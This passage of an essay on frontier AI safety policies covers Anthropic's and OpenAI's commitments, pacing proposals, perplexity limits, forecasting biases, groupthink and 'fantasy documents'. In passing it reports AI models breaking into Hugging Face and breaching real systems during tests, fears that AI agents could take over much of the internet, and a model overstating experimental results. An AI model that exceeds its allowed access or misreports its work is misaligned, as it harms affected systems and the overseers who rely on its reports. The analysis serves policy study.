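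Mowshowitz and Karnofsky disagree about what should follow. Mowshowitz argues that public anger was the only thing enforcing the promises, so a company that breaks one must face consequences. He now treats Anthropic's new commitments as statements of intent. Karnofsky sees the same anger as a reason to make fewer binding promises. Both may be right about how people and companies behave, and if so, the most important rules should not be left to voluntary promises. Karnofsky agrees that "we can't leave this up to the companies".

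Anthropic could also have given more notice. According to Thomas, staff could read early discussion of something like the new policy starting in January 2025, and more of them could see a close draft for at least three months before the policy came out. For those thirteen months, outsiders relied on a promise that people inside the company were already discussing how to replace. The current policy still allows Anthropic to publish a revision on the day it takes effect.

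### Pacing and a six-week delay

In February, Karnofsky did not believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's. By the autumn, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for slower progress, though neither based the call on a capability threshold.

In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense because models were too simple to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that an extra year or two would now be valuable. He changed his mind because AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer and because OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that a similar group of AI agents might be able to take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. He proposed that every lab give outside evaluators access similar to an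 employee's, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. He also proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on limits and that governments then seek a global agreement.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that the AI race was dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A slowdown that kept the labs in their current order would benefit the leader. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, but it is a good reason for someone else to set the terms.

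On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further by outlining a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and rules for pacing the frontier. Amodei still considered a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company had decided to require better alignment and security than it then had. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

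At the growth rates of nine- to 35-fold a year used earlier, effective compute grows 1.3- to 1.5-fold in six weeks. The delay's real effect is probably smaller, because Anthropic delayed only one training run, not all of its research. The main value of the delay may be the time it gives Anthropic to improve its security before the new model's weights exist.

The delay gives some support to Karnofsky's view that a company can act carefully without binding itself in advance, but it is less useful for predicting what Anthropic will do next time. In April, Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost. The six-week delay is probably too short to count. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argued that Anthropic's attempt to lead by example also draws other labs into a faster race, and that its example is still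 "woefully inadequate".

### Perplexity as a shared limit

On 23 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, instead called for industry-wide limits, with perplexity as a common measure (Stanciuc, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, 2026). A week later, the company's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, suggested that labs agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and raise that limit only when adequate safeguards are in place (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

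Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is the exponential of the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gives to each piece of text that actually comes next. A model that gives the right continuation a probability of one in eight every time has a perplexity of eight, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. If that probability rises to one in four, its perplexity falls to four. A lower perplexity means better prediction, so the industry's limit would be a level that no lab could go below without stronger safeguards.

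Perplexity is appealing because it is a number, so labs that use the same text and the same method can compare results directly, without arguing for months about whether a novice could really make a weapon. But perplexity measures general ability, and labs cannot tell from a score which dangerous things a model can do. The proposal would make the threshold easier to measure but only loosely related to harm.

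Anthropic's first plan for tracking effective compute had the same weakness because it relied partly on a model's error in predicting unseen text, which is what perplexity measures.

Labs could also get around a limit on perplexity by using reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting text. This is awkward for OpenAI, because the company had paused this kind of training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident.

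All the leading labs would still have to accept a better measure. Amodei had warned in September that some agreements between competitors about pace are legally difficult and need government support. Any shared limit would therefore depend on governments acting in time, as Anthropic's policy did in 2023.

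## Vivid scenarios, optimism and the record of forecasts

Anthropic's 2023 policy reflected expectations about testing, safeguards and governments, only some of which had come true by 2026. Since the 1970s psychologists have studied how imagining a future in detail affects people's judgement, and their results suggest which mistakes the drafters of such policies are likely to make. The target dates of many AI forecasts have also passed, so it is possible to check which mistakes forecasters made.

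### Imagined events seem more likely

For *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won. Those who imagined a Carter victory then thought Carter more likely to win than those who imagined a Ford victory did. Earlier researchers had found similar effects when people explained how an event might happen, and had attributed them to the act of explaining. But Carroll's students who also explained the result made much the same predictions as those who only imagined it.

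In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but imagining it had no such effect on their predictions of the team's record.

Carroll's students had no expertise and no responsibility for what they predicted, whereas a lab's threat modellers have both. But expertise and responsibility did not protect the professionals whom the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that Russia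 would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations.

The invasion and the suspension together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone, because relations might also break down for some other reason. Yet the average estimate was 0.14 per cent for the suspension and 0.47 per cent for the combination. Students made the same error about a flood that would drown more than a thousand people in North America. Their estimate was 2.2 per cent for the flood and 3.1 per cent for an earthquake in California causing such a flood. An added cause makes a story easier to believe, even though it is one more thing that has to happen.

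Critics have argued that people in such studies misread the word "probability". Tversky and Kahneman therefore ran a version that avoided the word and asked students to bet on one of several sequences of coloured die rolls. One sequence was the same as another but with an extra roll at the front, so it could not be the better bet. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65 per cent chose the longer sequence.

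Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version of the question, so none of them contradicted themselves. People encounter threat models in much the same way. An executive reads a detailed account of how a group obtains, grows and releases a pathogen, but has no bare statement of the same harm to compare it with.

### Two calculations

If an attack takes five steps and attackers have a 70 per cent chance of completing each step they reach, their chance of completing all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. A reader of the scenario sees five steps that would each probably work, and can easily conclude that the whole attack would probably work too.

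A threat model made of plausible steps is therefore not yet a forecast. Its drafters can get closer to one by estimating the probability of each step and multiplying, but the result depends heavily on details the threat model may leave out. For example, if the attackers can try every step twice, and the attempts are independent, their chance at each step rises to 91 per cent and their chance of finishing to 62 per cent.

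As in the ten-step task described earlier, modest gains at each step compound. If a model raises the chance of success at each of five steps from 70 to 90 per cent, the chance of completing all five rises from 17 to 59 per cent. Someone who looks only for a single step that the model transforms would miss this increase.

Suppose there are five independent routes to a catastrophe, each with a 10 per cent chance of happening over some period. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. A committee that takes the routes one at a time could reasonably call each of them unlikely, and so dismiss the combined risk. Tversky and Kahneman warned that people who judge by scenarios favour an outcome that needs a series of likely steps over an equally probable one that can come about in many unlikely ways.

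A lab can correct for this by estimating the chance that at least one item on its list happens, and by leaving some probability for routes nobody has listed. OpenAI's 2023 "tripwires" have an advantage here because they do not require any one route to be likely.

Real routes are rarely independent. If all five depend on a model that can troubleshoot laboratory work, they may become possible together or not at all. In the extreme case, the chance of any of them happening is only 10 per cent, but if one happens, they all do, and the lab has to deal with all five at once.

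Both errors can occur in the same document. If five independent routes each have the 17 per cent chance from the first calculation, there is a 60 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. Staff could overestimate the chance of each route succeeding and still underestimate the chance that at least one will.

### What scenario exercises do to experts

Imagining several futures, a common way to avoid fixating on one, can lead people to assign probabilities that are too high. Econlib (2006) describes experiments from a 2005 book by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked political experts to work through many possible futures for Canada and for the Japanese economy. Beforehand, each expert's probabilities added up to about 100 per cent, as they should. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada's futures added up to 158 per cent. If every probability had risen by the same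 proportion, an outcome that deserved 10 per cent would have received about 16 per cent.

The exercise made the experts less accurate, because they raised their estimates for events that then did not happen. It did the most damage to open-minded specialists in the subject, whom Tetlock calls "foxes" and who usually forecast better than "hedgehogs" with one big theory. Hedgehogs were less affected because they dismissed the odder possibilities. This is awkward for labs, which would want open-minded specialists for threat modelling.

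However, Canada did not break up. Scenario exercises tend to produce stories of dramatic change, and people who take those stories more seriously will forecast badly when little changes. In a field that changes as fast as AI, taking them more seriously might make people more accurate.

Other research suggests that scenarios can reduce overconfidence. In experiments that Schoemaker, a scholar of business strategy, published in 1993, his MBA students gave wider ranges for figures such as profit margins after using scenarios. He argued that scenarios work by using one bias to offset another. A detailed story makes an unwelcome future seem more likely than it should, which helps people who were too sure it would never happen.

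Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced their framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. It also improved the quality of their decisions more than traditional planning tools did, although the students rated that quality themselves.

The effect of scenarios on confidence varied across these experiments. In a 1996 experiment by Kuhn and Sniezek, psychology undergraduates who used scenarios became more confident than a control group, the opposite of Schoemaker's result. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) reviewed the literature in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* and found only these three experiments on managerial judgement, all with students.

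They therefore studied working experts, including transport executives and government planners, at three one-day workshops that American transport agencies were using to help choose investments for the next 30 years. The experts recommended for or against each investment before seeing any scenario, again after a morning spent on one scenario, and again after an afternoon spent on all of them.

At the ocean port workshop, average confidence was 0.811 before the exercise and 0.814 after it, although nearly 70 per cent of individual judgements had changed. Working with a single scenario made experts more favourable to investments that suited it. When they changed their minds about an investment that was useful in their scenario, 63 per cent of the changes were in its favour, compared with 47 per cent of changes overall. Experts who were certain at the start changed their minds about half as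 often as the average.

Phadnis and colleagues had no control group, so they cannot rule out that a day's discussion without scenarios would have had the same effect. Still, their results are probably the closest available to a lab's situation, and they suggest that the choice of future matters a good deal, especially if a team works through only one. What people have seen before the exercise can bias that choice. Studies of managers and students in *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* found that first showing people real but one-sided views of the business world could dramatically change the scenarios they built. Someone who works at a company racing to build AI has already been exposed to many one-sided views about AI.

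After using several scenarios, experts at the third workshop also moved towards more flexible plans. The share who wanted to commit money to specific projects fell from 65 to 50 per cent. Flexibility is usually useful when planning a port, but it is more awkward in a safety policy, because an if-then commitment is supposed to limit what the company can do later. A drafting team that carefully imagines many futures may write a policy too flexible to bind the company in any of them.

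### Why plans run late

People also imagine their own work going largely to plan. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) includes a study of 37 students who were finishing a thesis. On average they expected to need 34 days and took 56, and only about 30 per cent finished by the date they had predicted. Their average estimate of how long it would take if everything went as badly as it possibly could was 49 days, a week less than the thesis actually took.

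Students who thought aloud while predicting when they would finish their own work talked mainly about how the work would go, and rarely about how long earlier work had taken. When they did remember missing a deadline, they tended to blame something unusual that would not happen again. But people who predicted other students' completion times drew more on past experience and overestimated the time needed.

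Anthropic promised to write its ASL-4 tests before it reached ASL-3, and OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model became Critical. Both broken intentions look like this planning fallacy, because staff planned to finish a difficult piece of writing before a model made it urgent, but the model arrived before they had finished. Competing priorities could explain the delays as well as optimism can. The labs rarely publish their own estimates of how long safety work will take, so there is no way to measure the error as Buehler and colleagues did.

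### The record on capabilities

Forecasts about AI's abilities are much easier to score because people have given numbers. From June to October 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of accurate forecasts) took part in a tournament about long-term risks. By mid-2025, 38 of its questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Both underestimated progress in AI but overestimated progress in climate technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

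Forecasters in the tournament predicted results on three benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (many academic subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, experts had given the results that models achieved probabilities of 21, 25 and 44 per cent respectively, and superforecasters had given them 9, 7 and 20 per cent. One such result would be weak evidence against the forecasts, since events with a 25 per cent chance often happen. Three are stronger evidence, but they are not independent, because the same improvement in language models lay behind all of them.

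Forecasters made a larger error about biology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts and 22 top forecasters. Most thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

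Forecasts over shorter periods have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares predictions for 2025 with results. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40 per cent, and the best model scored 40.7. Forecasters were also about right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering. They expected 60 per cent on OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, and the result was 72.6. They were furthest off on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where they expected 62 per cent and the best model reached 82. Cybersecurity was also the area in which OpenAI had to deal with a possible Critical model at a few days' notice the following summer, but one benchmark is weak evidence that people underestimate cyber abilities in particular.

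In the errors described so far, AI capabilities arrived earlier than forecast. But forecasters overestimated how much AI would help a person at a laboratory bench. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the result of the trial with 153 novices. The median forecast was that 27 per cent of those using AI would complete the three core tasks, and 5.2 per cent did. Forecasters also expected 12 per cent of the internet-only group to finish, and 6.6 per cent did. Virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 40 per cent with AI and 30 per cent without it, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner.

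Within one subject, experts underestimated how well AI would do on written tests and overestimated how much it would help novices. A lab that relies on written tests for its warnings could be surprised first by how soon a model passes and then by how little that indicates about the danger. However, the laboratory result covers only the models of summer 2025, and the forecasters expected later models to help more.

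The two biology surveys also suggest that people who imagine a model reaching some level expect to be more alarmed than they or their colleagues are when one does. In the earlier survey, the median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent a year, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched the virologists on the troubleshooting test. AI soon did, yet when Parry and colleagues surveyed a different panel some months later, its median for a similar disaster was still 0.3 per cent. The comparison is loose because the panels and the exact questions differed. But a company that has promised to act at a threshold could easily react the same way when a model reaches it.

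In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the company's best-known dated forecast about its own work, an internal goal of having an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. He warned that the company might fail. Astra, released in September 2026, fixed most of the research bugs in OpenAI's own test, which is good work for an intern. But the models in Epoch AI's October study overstated the results of an experiment, and an intern who did that would soon be dismissed. The forecast was probably close to right, although "intern" is vague enough that OpenAI could have claimed success somewhat earlier or admitted failure somewhat later. A goal is also easier to meet than a forecast about the outside world, because the company can spend more to reach it.

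### Testing, safeguards and politics

For the other three subjects, the record is mostly expectations that a lab described later, without probabilities. Anthropic admits that it misjudged how clearly tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold and how soon governments would act. It correctly expected the ASL-3 safeguards to be practical and its policy to encourage other companies to adopt similar ones. Some competitors have built comparable filters for biological weapons.

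| Subject | Expectation | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Low odds for the scores models reached on three benchmarks (2022 tournament) | Models reached them by mid-2025 | AI came sooner |
| Capability | AI matches top virologists on a written test after 2030 | April 2025 | AI came sooner |
| Capability | 40% on FrontierMath and 62% on Cybench in 2025 | 40.7% and 82% | None on the first, AI came sooner on the second |
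| Capability | 27% of novices with AI complete three laboratory tasks | 5.2% | AI helped less |
| Capability | OpenAI has an automated research intern by September 2026 | Roughly met | Small, if any |
| Evaluation science | Tests will show when a model crosses a threshold | Long periods of doubt | Too hopeful |
| Safeguards | ASL-3 protections are practical | In use since May 2025 | None |
| Safeguards | OpenAI updates its framework before a model is Critical | Astra came first | Too hopeful |
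| Politics | Governments act as the dangers become clear | Transparency laws, but little federal action in the United States | Too hopeful |

The errors go in both directions, so a general optimism bias would not explain them. Forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on tests and overestimated how much it would help novices. Anthropic was too optimistic about evaluation and politics but judged the nearest-term safeguards well. These mistakes can still compound. A lab that expects capabilities later than they arrive, and good tests sooner, will have less time than it planned for and will spend part of that time unsure whether its models have crossed a threshold.

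The planning fallacy could explain why OpenAI had not updated its framework in time, but it does not explain the error about governments. In the experiments, people overestimated how long other people's work would take, so an observer with that habit would have expected governments to be slow.

No one has been able to score the most important beliefs about safeguards either. In the earlier biology survey, the median expert put the epidemic risk at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen orders and customers. The drop is encouraging, but so far both figures are only opinions about hypothetical conditions.

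### Money, uncertainty and hindsight

Besides bias, marketing could explain these errors. The Economist, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), suggested that some of the grandest claims about AI "may be made with at least one eye on marketing". Labs attract investors and staff by talking up their future models, so readers have good reason to discount their executives' predictions. But the independent forecasters in 2022 had nothing to sell and still expected too little from AI, so a claim that serves as marketing can also turn out to be accurate.

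Near a threshold, commercial pressure also pushes companies to understate what their models can do. A company gains by announcing that its models will soon be extraordinary, but it loses if it has to conclude that its current model is too dangerous to release. Karnofsky described this second kind of pressure at Anthropic. The same executive could exaggerate next year's model in an interview and play down this year's in a meeting, so the labs' forecasts should not be assumed to have a single commercial bias.

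Uncertainty explains some of the misses without any bias. A forecaster could reasonably have given governments a 60 per cent chance of acting in 2023, and even well-calibrated forecasts at that level fail 40 per cent of the time. Anthropic published no such figure. Its expectation might have been a confident prediction or a hope that its staff knew was fragile. These would call for different lessons, and it is unknown which is closer to the truth.

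Hindsight makes this harder to settle. Tetlock followed his experts' predictions for almost 20 years, and Collins's *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* reports that they later remembered giving higher odds to what had happened than they had. Hindsight could also have distorted Anthropic's later account of its 2023 hopes, although it usually makes people remember having been right, while Anthropic says it was wrong. But the errors Anthropic admits are also its reasons for rewriting the policy, which may have led it to stress them.

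A written, dated probability removes most of this doubt. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year project, records such forecasts from experts, superforecasters and the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the panel's eighth round, which repeated a question from summer 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040. The institute can therefore see how far opinion has moved without relying on memory.

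Labs could do the same. If Anthropic's staff kept the internal forecasts that its earlier policies required, the company could score them against more than two years of events. It is unknown whether the company has scored them.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Buehler and colleagues removed the optimism from some students' predictions by having them recall past projects and then describe how the present task might go if it followed the usual pattern. Recalling past projects was not enough on its own. Before a lab accepts a date for its next set of safeguards, it could compare how long its last three sets took to build with how long it had originally planned.

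A much larger experiment compared scenarios directly with base rates, or how often similar events happened in the past. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned volunteers to no training, scenario training or probability training, with each course taking about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to imagine more futures and to keep their probabilities from adding up to more than 100 per cent, the error Tetlock had found. Probability training taught them to look for comparable cases, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence.

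The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome and runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (completely wrong). It penalises confident mistakes heavily: someone who gives an event a 90 per cent chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it does not. Scenario training and probability training both improved accuracy over the first year, but probability training improved it more. Among people working alone, scores for forecasts made midway through a question's life averaged 0.40 with no training, 0.40 with scenario training and 0.36 with probability training. This gain was modest but took little effort. The result also suggests that scenarios do less harm when people have to check their arithmetic.

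The tournament showed that scores identify people worth listening to. The researchers put the top 2 per cent from the first year together in small teams, and in the second year these people scored 0.19 midway through a question, well ahead of every other group. Everybody in the tournament received scores, so it could not show whether scoring by itself makes people more accurate.

Base rates are a limited guide to AI because someone has to decide which cases are comparable. Superforecasters came closest on the novice trial, where it helps to know that beginners usually fail at difficult practical work. They did worse than the experts on the AI benchmarks, where the obvious comparison was with earlier progress, but progress then sped up. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that its panel's median forecasts for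 newer benchmarks were low again, despite that record. A lab would do better to ask both groups and examine why they differ.

Catastrophes are even harder to forecast. The tournament's questions stayed open for 102 days on average and hundreds of people answered them, so there was time for differences in skill to appear. Nobody can build a track record of forecasting pandemics caused with the help of AI. The review *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events* found fundamental weaknesses in every forecasting method it considered, including expert judgement, statistics and prediction markets, and concluded that scenario planning was problematic too. A lab can still score forecasts of the intermediate steps, such as when a model will pass a particular test or whether a filter will withstand a month of attacks.

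Tversky and Kahneman found that the wording of a question can prevent many errors. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Some 65 per cent gave the second group the higher figure, which is impossible. When students were asked instead how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25 per cent made the mistake, and only 11 per cent did if they had first estimated how many of the men were over 55. Threat modellers could make both changes by asking how many of 100 similar groups would get through each stage of an attack, and then how many would get through them all, instead of asking whether an attack is likely.

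Some organizations also use what the psychologist Gary Klein calls a premortem, in which participants assume that a plan has already failed and write down why. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tested it in 2010 on 178 people who were judging a plan for a flu epidemic, and found that it lowered their confidence more than other ways of criticising the plan did. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. Carroll's experiments suggest that picturing a failure would make it seem more likely even if the plan were sound. A premortem is therefore most useful for a lab's own schedules, where people are usually too optimistic, and less useful for estimating the chance of an attack that staff have already spent months imagining.

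## Groupthink and shared mental models

Averaging several people's judgements usually improves them, because some of the errors cancel out. The improvement shrinks if everybody makes the same error, and the group won't learn of an error if the one member who has spotted it keeps quiet. Lab staff set capability thresholds in groups, mostly in private, so both problems could arise.

### Janis and the Bay of Pigs

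In April 1961, a brigade of CIA-trained Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. Castro's forces defeated them within three days. The psychologist Irving Janis wanted to know how President Kennedy's very able advisers had accepted such a bad plan. In *Groupthink*, he argued that members of a close-knit group can want agreement so much that they stop appraising the alternatives realistically, usually without noticing.

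The planners assumed that obsolete bombers could destroy Castro's air force, that a small brigade could hold a beachhead against his army, and that the United States could keep its part in the invasion secret. According to Janis, none of the advisers questioned the CIA about its low opinion of Castro's forces. The historian Arthur Schlesinger, who worked for Kennedy, set out strong objections in a memorandum but said little in the meetings. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, took him aside at a birthday party and told him not to push the matter further. The secretary of state, Dean Rusk, did not pass on the objections of three officials who had learned of the plan.

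The president asked more sceptical questions than anyone, but he let the CIA representatives answer each doubt at once and didn't ask whether others shared it. At the most important meeting, he asked the members one by one for their votes but left out Schlesinger.

Janis identified eight symptoms of groupthink from this case and several others. Members feel invulnerable, explain away warnings, take their own morality for granted and hold crude stereotypes of their opponents. They press doubters to conform, censor themselves and mistake silence for unanimity. Some act as "mindguards", who keep unwelcome information from the leader, as Robert Kennedy and Rusk did.

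Janis later specified that groupthink requires a cohesive group. The risk is higher if the group is cut off from outsiders, has a leader who promotes a preferred answer, lacks a methodical procedure, or consists of people with similar backgrounds and beliefs. Stress also raises the risk, especially when the group faces an outside threat and has little hope of finding a better solution than the leader's.

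Many of these conditions could apply to a frontier lab. Its staff work under tight security, many of them share a mission, and they believe competitors are close behind. But the resemblance is worrying only if the conditions lead to bad decisions.

### How the theory fared in tests

*Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) found little support for the full groupthink theory. No study had tested the whole theory or produced results that all agreed with it. Most of the support came from case studies of disasters, and people who know that a decision ended badly tend to infer that the process was bad too. The experiments were also weak evidence because they gave students invented problems, often without a cohesive group.

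Cohesion, the condition Janis considered essential to groupthink, has especially weak support. In a 1985 experiment by Carrie Leana, members of less cohesive groups censored themselves more than members of cohesive ones, which makes sense because it is easier to tell friends that they are wrong.

Esser's 1998 review of historical cases and 11 laboratory studies, *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, was more sympathetic to the theory but also found little support for the role of cohesion. It found better evidence for two other conditions. Groups whose leaders pushed a solution generally discussed fewer facts and alternatives, and some evidence suggested that groups without a sound procedure made worse decisions. The most thorough historical study, by Philip Tetlock and colleagues in 1992, compared ten government decisions and also found that organizational and procedural faults mattered, while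 cohesion and stress did not.

Even the result about leaders needs some caution because, as Aldag and Fuller point out, a group whose leader discourages alternatives will almost by definition consider fewer of them. Later work found little support for the rest of the theory. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, describes an experiment from 2000 in which Won-Woo Park tested 23 of the theory's predictions. Two held, and seven came out significantly in the opposite direction.

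Researchers have also reinterpreted the original case of groupthink, the Bay of Pigs decision. Roderick Kramer argued in 1998, using newer records, that Kennedy relied on his own reading of the situation more than on any consensus among his advisers. Bertram Raven suggested in *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998) that group members tried to outdo each other in toughness towards an enemy. He added that the Watergate group came close to succeeding, so a good outcome doesn't prove that a group decided well.

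A friendly, like-minded safety team is therefore weak evidence of groupthink. More useful signs are whether the chief executive announces a preferred answer before the discussion starts and whether staff have to follow a set procedure. In an example Esser cites, the jury in the drug-trafficking trial of the carmaker John DeLorean met most of the conditions for groupthink but showed none of its symptoms. Two researchers attributed this to the jury's methodical way of working. Frontier safety policies also give staff a method, with written reports and named decision-makers, which probably protects against groupthink better than trying to make the team less close.

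### A common picture with something missing

A group can also overlook a danger without silencing anyone. A shared mental model is a common understanding of how something works, and Lim and Klein (2006) explain why teams benefit from one. When there is little time to talk, people who understand their task in the same way can anticipate what their colleagues will do. OpenAI's rule that staff have 30 minutes to rule out a security breach depends on this shared understanding. If the safety and research teams disagree about what counts as a breach, they could spend the half hour arguing.

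Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues tested the idea in *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (2000). They had 56 pairs of undergraduates fly missions in a computer combat simulation. Each student separately rated how closely various concepts were related, and the researchers used these ratings to measure how similar the partners' mental models were. Pairs with more similar models of the task, or of how to work as a team, went on to cooperate and perform better.

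Team members can share a mental model that is inaccurate, just as two pilots with the same faulty map can coordinate well and still fly into a mountain it omits. Measuring what a team believes is also difficult, and DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010) pooled earlier studies largely to work out how researchers should do it. A lab checking its own staff would also struggle to judge whether their shared model was accurate, because nobody yet knows the correct model of a future AI system.

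Groupthink and a shared blind spot need different remedies. Schlesinger knew what was wrong with the Bay of Pigs invasion, so an anonymous ballot might have brought out his objection. If nobody on a team has thought of a danger, everyone will give the same wrong answer even on an anonymous ballot, so the team needs someone who learned the subject elsewhere.

Labs sometimes suffer because their staff lack a shared understanding. Anthropic's staff disagreed about which insiders the ASL-3 standard covered, and they also understood the policy's central promise differently. Some told outsiders that it bound the company to pause, and Karnofsky accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

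### Fantasy documents

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke studied plans for disasters that nobody knows how to handle. Clarke called them "fantasy documents" because they had no chance of working but reassured the public, and the organizations that wrote them, that somebody was in control.

In *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, Clarke recalls visiting Valdez, the Alaskan port at the end of the oil pipeline, after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989. He found that the town had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill. The oil industry did have spill plans, with very exact figures. Of 4,000 barrels spilled, 400 would evaporate or weather away, skimmers would collect 1,000, and another 1,000 would disperse. Crews would recover 1,500 of the 1,600 that reached the shore, leaving 100.

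None of this came from experience with real spills. Clarke wrote that nobody had ever achieved a 20 per cent recovery on open water, which he would have called a success. The planners had taken assumptions from small spills in sheltered water, where a clean-up can work, and applied them to huge ones. Government officials approved the plans.

Guillén (2001), reviewing the book, thought its main contribution was to show how such plans turn uncertainty into a risk that people will accept. Electricity companies, for example, based their plans for nuclear accidents on their plans for storms. Guillén also criticized Clarke for never quite settling whether fantasy documents are merely useless or make disasters more likely by encouraging people to relax, though Guillén suspected the second. Clarke did not condemn all planning and described several disasters in which realistic plans had helped.

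Frontier safety policies most resemble the plans Clarke describes at their highest levels. When Astra approached the Critical level, OpenAI had to extend protections it had designed for a smaller danger. Unlike the oil companies, OpenAI had admitted that it had no standard for the larger danger. The doubtful part of its plan was its promise to halt.

The lower levels look less like fantasy because labs have used the safeguards and found faults in them. Anthropic left filters off its contractors' platforms for 11 months, a serious gap between plan and practice, but a company that only wanted to reassure people probably wouldn't have published it. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company also met a published goal almost three months early when it finished an automated system for attacking its biological weapons filters on 6 October 2026. It compared the system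 with the bug bounties it had run from April to September. Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself, so this is stronger evidence that it did real work than of how good the work was.

### Looking for traces in the public record

Evidence of groupthink would include objections that people made in private but dropped in the meeting. Such objections tend to surface late. Schlesinger published his regrets about the Bay of Pigs four years after the invasion, and the oldest frontier safety policy is only three years old. OpenAI promises to document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, but outsiders usually see only the reasons for the final decision. The lack of reported cases is therefore weak evidence that groupthink is absent.

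The public evidence mostly counts against groupthink. Janis expected groups affected by groupthink to stick to a failing policy out of loyalty, but Anthropic debated its most famous commitment for about a year and then dropped it. The Next Web reports that in August 2026 the company also downgraded its own verdict from February. Its employees have argued about the policy with critics on public forums under their own names.

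Janis also described a milder way of managing dissent, which may fit the labs better. President Johnson's circle tolerated doubters about the Vietnam War if they kept their doubts from outsiders and did not challenge the group's basic assumptions. When one of them, Bill Moyers, arrived at a meeting, Johnson greeted him as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Lab employees often break the first rule. It is harder to judge whether they follow the second, because one basic assumption at a company like Anthropic is that careful people should help build frontier AI. Amodei writes that the danger depends heavily on the choices of the people who build the technology, which makes taking part look responsible. Someone who rejects this assumption is unlikely to apply for a job there, so their criticism can be absent without anyone suppressing it.

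If several labs shared a blind spot, the same omission would appear in their work. A plausible example comes from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both found that their models had breached real systems during tests. Both companies had treated testing mainly as a way to measure danger, and the breaches showed that tests could also be dangerous. But OpenAI's earlier warning about sandboxes shows that its staff had thought of this danger and failed to guard against it. Two labs using similar methods could also make the same mistake independently.

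### One community, several policies

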